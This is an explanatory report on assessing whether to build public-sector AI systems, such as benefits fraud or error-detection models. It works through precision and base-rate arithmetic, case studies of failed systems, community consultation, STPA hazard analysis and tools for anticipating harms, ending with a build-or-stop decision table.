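| Error detection and mitigation (supporting) | How hard is it to notice a mistake and put it right? | A lawyer must check every citation in a chatbot's draft, which can use up the time saved |

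The questions about data help a team estimate how well the system would perform, and those about users' expectations and error detection help it judge how serious an error would be. Throughout, Saxena and colleagues ask whether the system would regularly add to the existing risk. For example, drivers already swerve out of their lanes without AI, but a warning system with frequent false alarms could distract them and make accidents more likely.

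#### Fraud at a bank and fraud at a benefits office

One of the paper's case studies compares two products from Thomson Reuters, an information company that sold fraud detection to banks and retailers before offering it to public agencies. Financial firms use CLEAR to look for signs of fraud in transaction records and to block suspicious payments or hold them for review. Fraud Detect looks for signs of fraud in applications for public benefits, using government records, social media, credit reports and housing records, and can deny or suspend an application.

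Saxena and colleagues judge that CLEAR needs only moderate performance, because staff can release a payment held by mistake. Fraud Detect needs excellent performance, because a mistake can leave a family without income.

The data make this harder. Banks have fairly clean transaction records, while public agencies keep separate and sometimes contradictory records that suit their own operations. The data also leave out things a civil servant might consider, such as a recent change in someone's life or their efforts to find work. Fraud Detect is therefore likely to perform worse than CLEAR, even though its task requires better performance. Its mistakes would also affect some groups more than others, since some groups use public benefits much more.

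The comparison shows why success at a bank is poor evidence that a tool will work in a benefits office. It also depends heavily on judgements about how serious an error is, and a bank customer whose rent payment is on hold might not agree that the error is mild.

A team that finds a mismatch can sometimes remove it by changing what happens after a prediction. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, and a high score can lead to an investigation of the family. The county later built another model, Hello Baby, from similar records. It predicts which newborns are at risk of entering foster care by the age of three, so that the county can offer their parents voluntary help. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary offer, and families the model misses can still use services open to everyone. Saxena and colleagues conclude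 that moderate performance is enough for Hello Baby, although they give no figures on whether it has helped families.

#### Does the method lead to better decisions?

Nobody has shown yet that teams using the matrices build safer systems. Saxena and colleagues themselves placed the case-study systems on the matrices, and they already knew which ones had caused trouble. It is much easier to see that Fraud Detect belongs in a red square after reading about its victims. The researchers describe the matrices as a way to structure discussion and call their assessment preliminary.

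A follow-up, *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), tested a related tool with 15 practitioners in four teams. Each team spent about 50 minutes rating and discussing six ideas for AI in education. All four teams rated software to grade teachers and software to spot cheating in exam rooms as high risk and low benefit. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen some of the ideas because they were risky, and nobody built any of the systems.

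The teams quickly agreed on the risks but argued longer about the benefits, often asking who would receive them. They also tended to improve an idea rather than reject it. For example, one participant suggested that an essay-grading system could show teachers sample essays for comparison instead of giving marks.

Most participants had no say in which new products their organisation made. Those who did reported that board members or investors often overrode the final decision in favour of ambitious, risky ideas, so a better rating sheet will not help much if the people with the final say never read it.

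### Working out the errors

Words like "moderate" and "severe" have to become numbers before an office can decide. Say the benefits office wants a model to flag applications in which its own staff have made a mistake. Its recheck of 500 applications suggests a base rate of 3%, meaning that about 300 of its 10,000 applications a year contain such a mistake. The office expects a model to catch 80% of them and to wrongly flag 10% of all other applications:

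| | Staff made a mistake | Staff made no mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 240 out of 1,210, or about 20%. Four flags in five are wrong because correct applications vastly outnumber those with mistakes. (About 70 of the false flags would fall by chance on applications with some other error, which the example ignores.)

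The model is still much better than chance, since checking 1,210 applications at random would find only about 36 mistakes. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this improvement, because the model classifies 89.7% of applications correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would classify 97% correctly.

The general formula is:

Precision = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of mistakes that the model catches, and f is the share of other applications that it wrongly flags. To reach a precision of 50%, the office would have to cut f from 10% to about 2.5%. Raising c to 100% would lift precision only to 24%, so a developer who promises to catch more mistakes is not solving the main problem, which is the high rate of wrong flags.

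Even careful writers can confuse these rates. Saxena and colleagues write that Fraud Detect denied more than half of legitimate claims in California, leaving about 600,000 people without help. But Srinivasan and Laird, apparently describing the same episode, write that more than half of the 1.1 million invalidated claims were legitimate, which describes precision. The 600,000 figure fits their account, since it is about 55% of 1.1 million. Calculating the share of legitimate claims that the system denied would also require the total number of legitimate claims.

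#### When is a flag worth it?

With 970 false flags for every 240 correct ones, flagging does more good than harm only if the benefit of a correct flag is more than about four times the harm of a false one. That depends on how the office responds to a flag.

In one design, a caseworker rechecks each flagged application at a cost of $30 while payments continue. If correcting a mistake brings a household $600, a correct flag is worth a net $570 and a false one costs $30, a ratio of 19 to 1. The office and its claimants together gain about $108,000 a year.

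In another design, the software suspends the payment until a caseworker rechecks the application. If a suspension costs a household $200 in late fees and borrowing, a correct flag is worth $370 and a false one costs $230. The ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, and the same model causes a net loss of about $134,000 a year.

These figures leave out the cost of the model. If the model cost $1 million spread over five years, it would cost more than even the better design brings in. A national agency with a million applications and the same error rates would gain about $10.8 million a year from the better design, so it could easily afford the model.

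#### How the base rate changes the answer

The office's sample also gave base rates for fraud and for applicants' mistakes on the form. If a model caught 80% of each and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, the results would be very different:

| What the model looks for | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | How many times the harm of a false flag a correct one must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
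| Fraud | 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% | 12.4 |
| Staff mistakes | 3% | 240 | 970 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Mistakes on the form | 6% | 480 | 940 | 34% | 2.0 |
| Any wrong payment | 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% | 1.1 |

Fraud is the hardest case because it is rare and a false accusation does a lot of harm. The office would accuse or investigate about 12 innocent people for every person it caught.

A base rate can also fall after the office starts using a model. If better training halved the number of staff mistakes, the same model would produce 120 correct flags and 985 false ones, and its precision would drop to 11%. Caseworkers who find that about nine flags in ten are wrong may stop reading them carefully. Saxena and colleagues cite this kind of alert fatigue as one reason Epic's sepsis model failed.

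The base rate is uncertain. Finding 15 staff mistakes in a sample of 500 is consistent with a true rate from about 1.7% to 4.9%, which would put precision between 12% and 29%.

The expected error rates are usually even less certain, because the model does not exist yet. The office can check results from similar systems and ask two experienced caseworkers to recheck the same files separately. If they often disagree about what counts as a mistake, the records may contain too many wrong labels to train or test a model properly.

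It should then calculate a range. A poor model might catch 60% of staff mistakes and wrongly flag 15% of other applications, so the benefit of a correct flag would have to be about eight times the harm of a false one. A good model might catch 90% and wrongly flag 5%, which lowers the required ratio to 1.8. Rechecking while payments continue has a ratio of 19, so it does more good than harm with either model, but suspending payments has a ratio of only 1.6, so it does more harm than good with both. The office can therefore reject automatic suspension without knowing how good the model will be.

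### Systems that do not work

Error rates are only one part of feasibility. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that people who debate the ethics of AI often assume that a system works, and skip the question of whether it does. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into four kinds. The last column below adds what an early assessment could reasonably hope to find:

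| Kind of failure | Example | What an early assessment could find |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Judging from a face whether someone is a criminal | That a photograph does not contain the answer |
| Engineering failure | A formula for disability support in Idaho, whose developers had to throw out two thirds of their records because of errors | The poor state of the records, but not later programming mistakes |
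| Failure after deployment | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches | That officers might use poor photographs, but not how often |
| Communication failure | ScaleFactor, a start-up, sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand | That the seller has no convincing evidence, if the buyer asks for a trial |

Some tasks are impossible in principle and others only in practice. Raji and colleagues put predictive policing in the second group because it needs accurate records of when and where crimes occur, and police records leave out many crimes. They add that a task may be impossible for one developer but possible for another with better data. They also concede that claims of impossibility can rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, so an assessor may need other evidence to persuade a sceptical manager.

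A British case shows what can happen when nobody establishes a system's error rate. After reports that international students had paid others to take their English tests, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for impostors. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, or about 34,000. The Home Office began cancelling visas without getting an expert opinion on the method, though it could have asked for the error rate first. Experts later disagreed about that rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. If those estimates refer to the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,200 genuine tests were classified as invalid.

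Raji and colleagues do not precisely define a working system. A vendor's specification may be too weak a standard for the problem, and "meeting stakeholder expectations" would count almost every ethical complaint as a failure. Neither their collection nor the harmful cases in the AI Mismatches study can show how common failure is. The two studies are also not independent, because Saxena and colleagues used the same database and Raji's taxonomy.

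### Feasibility estimates go out of date

Saxena and colleagues gave medical diagnosis by large language models as an example of an infeasible concept, arguing that its errors would be severe, hard to detect and hard to correct. They cited a 2024 study of the models' limitations in clinical decisions. In June 2025, two months after the conference where their paper appeared, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that a Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

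Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced fuller results, which the company published in *Science*. The system uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult journal cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials, and 80% of emergency department cases, compared with 47% for physicians.

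An assessor can therefore no longer reject a diagnostic tool on the grounds that language models are bad at diagnosis, but the results do not show whether a hospital should use one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026, in Ukrainian) adds that the study compared the system with generalists working alone, although specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases.

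The score also only partly answers Saxena and colleagues' original objection, which was about errors that are hard to notice. A system that is right 83% of the time is wrong in about one case in six, and a hospital needs to know whether a doctor would notice those errors. Base rates also matter, because journals select unusual cases, whereas many patients in an ordinary clinic have nothing serious. A good score on journal cases therefore can't show how often the system would alarm healthy people or send them for unnecessary tests.

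Different uses of the same concept also need separate estimates. A tool that suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor, who then orders a test to confirm one, can be useful with moderate performance, but a tool that diagnoses and treats patients on its own needs much better performance and much stronger evidence.

Other judgements from the same period have also become dated. Saxena and colleagues wrote that language models lacked the grasp of time needed to put the *Star Wars* films in order, a task that a news site's chatbot had got wrong. An assessor can now check in a minute whether that is still true by asking a current model. According to *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models* (2025), the work behind Yildirim's grid deals almost entirely with narrow AI (systems made for one task), so its examples are a weak guide to what general-purpose models can do.

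Some obstacles remain even when models improve. A better model still can't infer criminality from a face, recover data on unreported crimes, or detect a benefit claimant's new job if it isn't in any record. An assessor who rejects a proposal should write down whether the obstacle was the model's ability or missing information. If it was ability, the assessor should also write down the date of the decision, the name of the model and a plan to test again.

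Required performance usually changes more slowly. The benefits office can work out now that half its flags for staff mistakes will be right if the false-flag rate falls to 2.5%, and this will hold until the base rate or the share of mistakes caught changes. When a promising model appears, the office can test it on the 500 applications it has already rechecked. Of the 485 without a staff mistake, a model with a 10% false-flag rate would wrongly flag about 48, and one with a 2.5% rate about 12, so the sample is large enough to tell them apart. But with only 15 staff mistakes in the sample, a model that caught 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%, and the office would have to recheck more applications to narrow that range.

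## Finding out who could be harmed and how

The case against automatic suspension rested partly on an estimate that a suspended payment would cost a household $200 in late fees and borrowing. That estimate leaves out families evicted over one late rent payment, and claimants so frightened by the letter that they never apply again. The benefits office can't estimate how likely or how severe a harm is if nobody has thought of it, so it has to look for possible harms first.

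It can ask the people affected, analyse the design as a safety engineer would, or use cards, questions and AI tools to help its own staff imagine what might go wrong:

| | Asking affected people | Hazard analysis | Prompted imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Local contacts, money for participants, and a decision that is still open | A proposed design, and people who know how the work really gets done | A description of the idea, and an hour or two of the team's time |
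| What it finds | Harms that people know from experience, and wrong assumptions about their lives | Dangerous combinations of people and software, even when each works as intended | A long list of possible harms, many of them already familiar |
| How it fails | The office hears from the wrong people, or listens and changes nothing | Analysts draw the process as the manual describes it, or leave somebody's loss off the list | The team mistakes a long list for a complete one |

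### Asking affected people

Claimants know things the office's records do not contain. Someone in shared housing could tell the office that letters there often go missing, which is a serious problem for any design that treats an unanswered letter as an admission of fraud.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, published in May 2026, sets out a way of collecting this knowledge. Data & Society, a research institute, spent 18 months piloting its methods and produced the toolkit with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. The toolkit is for organisations without a large technical team, which can use it in six phases: problem formulation, the request for information from vendors, the pilot, the assessment of the pilot, deployment, and the response to a crisis. It recommends starting as early as possible.

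Staff choose community organisations and then hold two sessions with each. One is a 90-minute introduction to AI. In the other, staff briefly present the proposed system, and participants spend an hour discussing their hopes, expectations and concerns. Staff then analyse what they heard and write a report, which Data & Society recommends publishing and sharing with the participants.

The toolkit lists what an agency should pay for, including gift cards for participants, a fee for the community organisation, interpreters, food and childcare, but gives no amounts. A sample invitation in the GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* offers each participant $100 per session and the organisation $300, for groups of up to eight. The handbook also recommends choosing at least three groups. If the benefits office held both sessions with three groups of eight and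 paid each organisation once, it would spend $5,700. Even with interpreters, childcare and staff time added, the total would be small compared with $1 million for a model. The delay may matter more to managers, since the Coalition expects a typical engagement to take two to six months.

#### Whom to invite

Staff use the handbook's worksheet to look for evidence that a technology works less well for some people, and to think about groups the agency rarely consults, including its own front-line workers. This is better than inviting claimants at random. Suppose that 2% of claimants rely on a child to translate the office's letters. A random group of 24 claimants would have a 38% chance of including at least one of them. If 20% of the members of a local migrants' association rely on a child for this, a random group of eight members would have an 83% chance.

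Neither group could tell the office how common the problem is, and Data & Society says that its process does not quantify a system's effects. With the health care algorithm that used cost to represent need, patients might well have seen why cost was a poor proxy, but it took medical records to show how large the disparity was. The handbook is less careful about what consultation can find, suggesting that patients' groups would probably have raised the right questions if they had heard about the algorithm.

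Consultation can change what a system looks for. The city of San José planned to test AI that detects objects on its streets, and asked residents about it through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and discussions with groups such as cycling advocates. Residents raised privacy concerns, so the city dropped plans to detect homeless encampments and graffiti, and began with potholes and rubbish. This is the GovAI Coalition's own account, and the Coalition wants agencies to consult more, but the change it reports is specific and outsiders can check it.

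#### Starting with the problem

San José's residents were still discussing a technology that the city had already chosen. The Coalition's worksheet has the same limitation, because its first question is which AI system the agency proposes to use. If the benefits office opens a session by presenting a fraud model, claimants can comment on the letters and the appeals process, but they may never get to say that the form is confusing. The office could instead start by asking what goes wrong when people apply, and present the model later.

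People without technical training can take part in that discussion. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes studies where researchers used comic strips and similar prompts to discuss AI projects with community members. Participants questioned whether the developers' technical version of the problem was relevant to them, and pointed out wider causes the developers had missed.

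Community-based system dynamics, which Martin and colleagues proposed for machine learning in 2020, gives such a discussion a structure. Participants draw the causes and effects around a problem as arrows and look for loops, in which an effect feeds back into its own cause. Claimants and caseworkers at the benefits office might draw two:

- Wrong payments lead to more phone calls, so caseworkers have less time for each application and make more wrong payments.
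- Investigations frighten claimants, who stop reporting changes in their income. This leads to more wrong payments, and then to more investigations.

If the second loop is real, a fraud model could increase the number of wrong payments. But the arrows show only what participants believe, so the office should test them where it can. For the first loop, it could check whether caseworkers make more mistakes in weeks with more calls.

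#### When consultation is token

An agency can hold every session in the toolkit without changing anything, which researchers call "pseudo-participation". Saxena and colleagues acknowledge in their workshop proposal that there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. Some of the arguments in the Coalition's handbook for persuading reluctant managers to consult the public could encourage pseudo-participation. Although some are about meeting residents' needs, others promise that early engagement will reduce public resistance and let the agency "shape the narrative", and a manager who accepts only those has no reason to act on what people say.

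The handbook warns against token engagement and asks agencies to choose in advance how much influence the public will have, on a scale from informing people to letting them make the final decision. A meeting that only informs people is honest if the agency says that is its purpose. Engagement is token when the agency asks for advice on something it has already decided.

Before the first session, the benefits office should write down which decisions are still open and who will make them. Afterwards it can publish each main concern alongside its response, and give a reason wherever it did nothing. If claimants raised 12 concerns and the office changed only the wording of a letter, everyone will see that. A count of changes would be easier to game, because an office could accept ten trivial suggestions and ignore the one that mattered. It would also be unfair to an office whose plan was already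 sound or whose participants disagreed.

### Hazard analysis

Claimants can describe how a late payment affects them, but they can't see the queue of unchecked cases that delayed it. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long found such problems by analysing systems on paper.

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, one of their older methods, analysts list the ways each part of a system could fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. This works well for a car tyre but less well when the danger comes from parts working as intended. Michigan's software recorded fraud when claimants did not reply because its designers had programmed it to, so a search for faulty components could have missed the problem.

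System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for dangerous interactions instead. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, explain its four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** A loss is damage to something that a stakeholder values, and a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to one. A roofing company might list a worker's death as a loss and work beside a bare edge as a hazard. Analysts also draw a boundary around what they can control, since the company can put a fence on this roof but not on the neighbour's.
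2. **Control structure.** Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, takes actions and receives feedback. It also has a rule for deciding what to do and a picture of the situation, which may be wrong.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action in the diagram, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to fail to take it, or to take it at the wrong time.
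4. **Causes.** Analysts ask why a controller might act in that way. Feedback may be missing, for example, or the rule may be a bad one. They then write safety requirements to prevent it.

#### One line for the benefits office

Suppose the office is considering the design in which software suspends the payment on every flagged application until a caseworker rechecks it. One line of the analysis might look like this:

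| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A family loses its home |
| Hazard | An eligible family has no income when the rent is due |
| Control structure | The software suspends payments, caseworkers recheck and release them, and families report problems by phone |
| Unsafe control action | A caseworker releases a payment too late, when the family is eligible and its rent is due |
| Causes | Caseworkers cannot see when rent is due, phone staff cannot mark a case as urgent, and flags arrive faster than caseworkers can recheck them |
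| Requirement | The software releases any payment that nobody has rechecked within three days |

A full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: who acts, what the action is, how it goes wrong, in what circumstances, and which hazard it leads to. Here the caseworker's action is to release a payment, and it goes wrong because it comes too late.

The last cause in the table is easy to overlook. The model for staff mistakes would flag about 1,210 applications a year, or 23 a week. If caseworkers can recheck 20 a week, 170 households will be waiting by the end of the first year, and the newest will wait more than eight weeks. This would happen even if the model performed exactly as predicted and no caseworker made a mistake.

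The requirement then needs its own analysis, because automatic release could pay someone who is not eligible. The office may decide this is the smaller harm, or it may return to the design that continues payments during the recheck.

STPA produces scenarios but does not estimate how likely they are. It also depends heavily on its first step, listing the losses to prevent. If nobody lists "people stop applying for benefits they need" as a loss, none of the later steps will lead to it. Claimants are probably the best people to identify these losses, so the office should hold its sessions with them before the engineers draw the control structure.

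#### Does the method suit AI?

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) first asked 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies how they do this work. Most began by using earlier research and brainstorming to map possible harms. The practitioners wanted to involve affected communities but often lacked the time or money. They also disagreed about what a risk was. One product manager said that sociologists start from harm, while "engineers often think of it in the failure perspective".

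The interviewer then spent about five minutes introducing each of the two safety methods and ten minutes discussing it. The researchers concluded that the methods could give this work a structure it lacked, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Product teams earn credit for launching products, and one analyst described risk assessment as work that "can inhibit the bottom line". In some companies, review was optional. Sometimes nobody knew who was responsible for a component, or the people who found a risk had no power to act on it. Diagramming the system better will not solve those problems, although STPA at least requires analysts to name who controls what.

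These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of whom worked at large companies. Martelaro and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight participants and reached a less hopeful conclusion, that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

The 2024 study by Rismani and colleagues went further by carrying out the analysis on three systems:

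- In the Netherlands, a simple statistical model predicts sepsis in premature babies, and a doctor decides what to do.
- In Canada, researchers are developing a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human decision each time.
- Artists use image generators to draft storyboards for videos.

The researchers found that the four steps work for AI but need some adaptation, because AI systems can be opaque, act with little supervision and produce complicated outputs. These difficulties vary a lot between systems, and a simple sepsis model poses fewer of them than an image generator. The researchers wrote a guideline called PHASE based on their experience. They report that the analysis helped them find hazards that build up from several unrelated problems, and trace each harm to someone who could prevent it.

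The researchers chose the cases partly because they could work closely with the development teams, and for the insulin system they met monthly for eight months. A benefits office that buys a finished product may not get such close access. The evidence shows that STPA can be applied to AI, but because it comes from analysts reflecting on their own work, it only weakly supports the claim that STPA finds more harms than a method that takes less work.

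#### A number for people and organisations

Flehmig and colleagues accept STPA as a way of identifying risks, but they would still multiply the calculated risk by their sociotechnical factor. This factor is greater than 0 and at most 2, so it can lower or raise the risk. It depends on how openly the system's developers explain its limits, how well its operators are trained, and how seriously the organisation takes safety.

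In their hydrogen example, an AI system warns operators if escaping gas is about to reach a flammable level. The example compares a basic design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its inputs. An ordinary calculation would normally show that these extra components reduce the risk, but it could easily leave out whether the operators know how to respond to them.

A single factor is a poor way to fill this gap. Suppose training would halve the chance that caseworkers approve a wrong flag. It would not reduce the risk from a power cut that delays every payment, but lowering the factor to account for the training would reduce both risks in the calculation. Flehmig and colleagues also give no formula for combining the three ingredients, so two people assessing the same office could choose very different values for the factor. The ingredients are more useful as prompts in the last step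 of STPA.

### Prompted imagination

The approach that takes the fewest resources is for a team to imagine what could go wrong. Question lists such as the Situate AI Guidebook help, and since 2023 researchers have built tools that use language models to suggest harms.

AHA! and Farsight are two forerunners. AHA! takes a description of how an organisation plans to use an AI system and generates examples of harm to different people. Farsight works while a developer is writing a prompt for an AI application. It finds news of past incidents that resemble the application and draws an editable tree of possible uses, the people affected and the harms.

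Three studies from 2026 tested newer ways of prompting people. They measured how many ideas people had, how highly raters scored those ideas, or what users thought of the tool. None followed a product after launch to see which of the predicted harms occurred.

#### AI help in brainstorming

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) reviewed eight existing tools and found that all were for people working alone. They ran 15 workshops to find out whether AI could help a team.

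In the first five, 28 people helped design an AI assistant. An early version offered its own ideas every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when asked. It could give hints, group similar ideas, and find real incidents related to a risk.

The other ten workshops, with 54 people, compared teams with and without the assistant. Each team acted as developers of either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys, and listed its benefits, its risks and ways to reduce those risks. Some teams used a Futures Wheel, in which people repeatedly ask what would happen next. Others imagined what a particular person would see, hear, think and feel, and some of the chatbot teams brainstormed without any method.

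Five raters then scored each idea. They came from a pool of 90 people, recruited online, who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All ideas | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
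| Plausibility of risks (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |

For the chatbot, teams using AI produced 48% more ideas, and raters generally scored them as more plausible, more likely and easier to apply. For the kidney system, the increase was 41% based on the counts, although the figure in the paper's text is 22%. Ratings improved on only a few points for that system: raters judged the risks more specific to kidney allocation and the mitigations more likely to work.

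The row for risks matters most for finding harms, and the gain there is much smaller. Only 16 of the 79 extra ideas about the chatbot were risks, and only 4 of the 40 about kidneys. The assistant mainly helped teams think of more benefits and mitigations.

The numbers are also less reliable than they look. Ten workshops covered ten combinations of topic, method and AI help, so each combination seems to have had one team. The chatbot results come from about three teams with AI and three without, so one unusually talkative team could account for much of the difference. The raters were not transplant specialists either, so their scores for the kidney system reflect what seemed plausible to lawyers and engineers.

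In workshops assessing a chatbot, teams that used the AI assistant also reported less anxiety than teams without it (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5), more confidence in their ability to assess risks, and more willingness to recommend the chatbot to friends or family. Govers and colleagues count these as improvements, but the teams with AI had listed more risks, and nobody had made the chatbot any safer during the workshop. If a tool makes assessors more comfortable with a product that has not changed, they may stop looking for risks too soon. One participant noticed that people under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

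Participants mostly preferred to think of their own ideas first and to use AI for sorting, for checking, or when they were stuck. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. The risks people thought of tended to concern society and the long term, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model itself could do. This is a good reason for the benefits office to let its staff list risks before anyone opens a chatbot. The AI can then look for gaps in that list.

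#### Learning from past incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses past incidents to anticipate how a new AI product could cause harm. The system holds 2,034 reported incidents and 10,443 AI products. When a user describes a new product, the language model GPT-4o classifies it by features such as the type of technology, the field and the intended users. The system then ranks past incidents by how well their features and descriptions match the product, and shows the top five. For each one, a language model writes a scenario of how something similar could happen again, rates its likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests mitigations.

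Comparing features can lead to better matches than comparing descriptions alone. For an email marketing tool, the system returned a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler system that compared only the descriptions' wording returned one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

GPT-4o, acting as the judge, chose RiskLens's suggestion over the simpler system's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking, so the ranking may have learned GPT-4o's preferences. To check this, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the judgements. They agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time, which is reassuring, although both belonged to the research team.

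The researchers also tested RiskLens on 150 products collected after the original data, and GPT-4o preferred the system's suggestions 85% of the time. This shows that the ranking still worked for newer products, but not that RiskLens predicted what would go wrong with them.

Twenty-one people with AI experience, mostly students and researchers, then used RiskLens to plan a risk assessment. They rated their own plans more highly afterwards on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. One participant said their judgement had begun as "just like a gut feeling" and the incident reports helped them justify it. But nobody else rated the plans, and no comparison group spent the same time thinking without the tool. People often improve a plan when they return to it, so Tang and colleagues are right not to credit RiskLens with the whole change.

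The most useful result may be the participants' criticism that the system ignored which vulnerable groups an incident affected, which country's laws applied and what safeguards were already in place. The researchers added 13 features in response. An assessor reading about a past incident should consider the same factors. For example, Michigan's experience is highly relevant to an office that plans to act on unanswered letters, but much less so to one that phones every claimant before acting.

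A collection of incidents can only contain harms that somebody noticed and reported. Households that a system quietly underpays may never appear in one.

#### Cards that set values against harms

Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, kept AI out of the process because they worried that designers would hand it judgements they ought to make themselves. Their toolkit has a guide to eight things AI can do, such as detect or forecast, and 24 cards about values and potential harms. Designers place two of the cards along the axes of a chart and see where their idea falls.

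In the first test, 30 designers watched videos about an early version of the toolkit and gave it 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness, but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Many did not want to leave the software they normally worked in, so the researchers moved the toolkit into that software. Designers also objected to giving each value a score from 1 to 7, and the researchers removed the scores.

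Another 12 designers then spent about 45 minutes using the new version to develop an idea. One had planned an app that suggested breaks when it detected that a student was stressed. After putting the "autonomy" card next to another card, the designer realised that the app was making the student's decision for them, and restructured the idea. A second designer's idea gave every resident a personalised feed of neighbourhood news. The chart led the designer to ask whether residents who all saw different news were really living together, and to add a shared feed.

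Designers who started using the harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major changes to their ideas, compared with 1.84 for those who started later. This is weak support for thinking about harm early, because the designers chose when to use the cards, and the more reflective ones may have picked them up sooner. The averages also need an explanation, because a group of 12 or fewer people making whole numbers of changes cannot average 3.26 or 1.84.

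The designers' changes of direction were not necessarily improvements, and nobody built the apps to find out. The study also did not compare the cards with another toolkit or with a plain conversation about harm. It did show that designers will rethink an idea when prompted at a stage when rethinking takes little effort.

### Checking predictions against what happens

Better evidence would come from comparing predicted harms with those that later occur, and any organisation that launches a system can start collecting it. Suppose the benefits office lists 20 possible harms before launch and takes steps to prevent eight of them. A year later it finds that ten harms have occurred. Six were among the 12 listed harms that it had done nothing about, and four were not on the list.

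The list therefore covered six of the ten harms the office found. Half of the 12 predictions the office did not act on came true. It should score the eight it did act on separately, because a harm that never happened may have been a false alarm or may have been prevented. The office should also consider how serious the four new harms were, since one eviction matters more than several unnecessary phone calls.

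The office has to look for harms a year later, or it will count only the ones that led to complaints. It could return to the community groups it consulted at the start and phone a random sample of claimants, including some who stopped applying. If it also records where each prediction came from, it can begin to compare the methods of predicting harm. It might learn, for example, that claimants predicted four of the six harms and the AI tool only one. One office's results would prove little, but 50 offices could pool theirs to get stronger evidence.

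Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing the tools on past products. They could give a tool only the description of a product at launch and count how many of the product's later incidents it predicts. The main difficulty is that a language model may have already read about those incidents. Researchers would therefore need to use incidents that came to light after the model's training data ended, and to give the same descriptions to a group of people who had not heard of the products. Govers and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o, both of which are now well behind the best models. Running the test on newer models as well would show whether they predict harm better or only produce longer lists.

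## Deciding whether to build

The assessor at the benefits office now has cost comparisons, a range of likely error rates and a list of possible harms. Somebody has to use these to decide whether to build the system, build it under conditions, reformulate the problem, or stop.

The office should first look for flaws that rule the design out, such as a legal requirement it cannot meet or records that lack what the model has to learn. It should not score each finding and add up the scores, because a good result on one point can't make up for a fatal flaw on another. A cheap model that predicts the wrong thing, for example, is still useless. The office should then compare the system with the best alternative. If the system passes both checks, most remaining doubts will concern how well it works in practice, and a small, reversible trial may settle them.

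| Proposal | What the assessment found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule that tells staff to phone applicants whose answers conflict | Even after the office starts accepting tax returns, the rule would bring households about $58,000 a year for $22,000, and its worst error is an unnecessary call | Build |
| A national agency's model for mistakes on the form | After the same policy change, it would still correct about 16,800 mistakes a year if it performs as hoped | Build under conditions |
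| A model that suspends payments when staff may have made a mistake | Suspension does more harm than good even with a good model | Reformulate, so that payments continue during the recheck |
| A fraud model trained on past findings | The findings record whom the office investigated, and a better target has too few cases | Stop |

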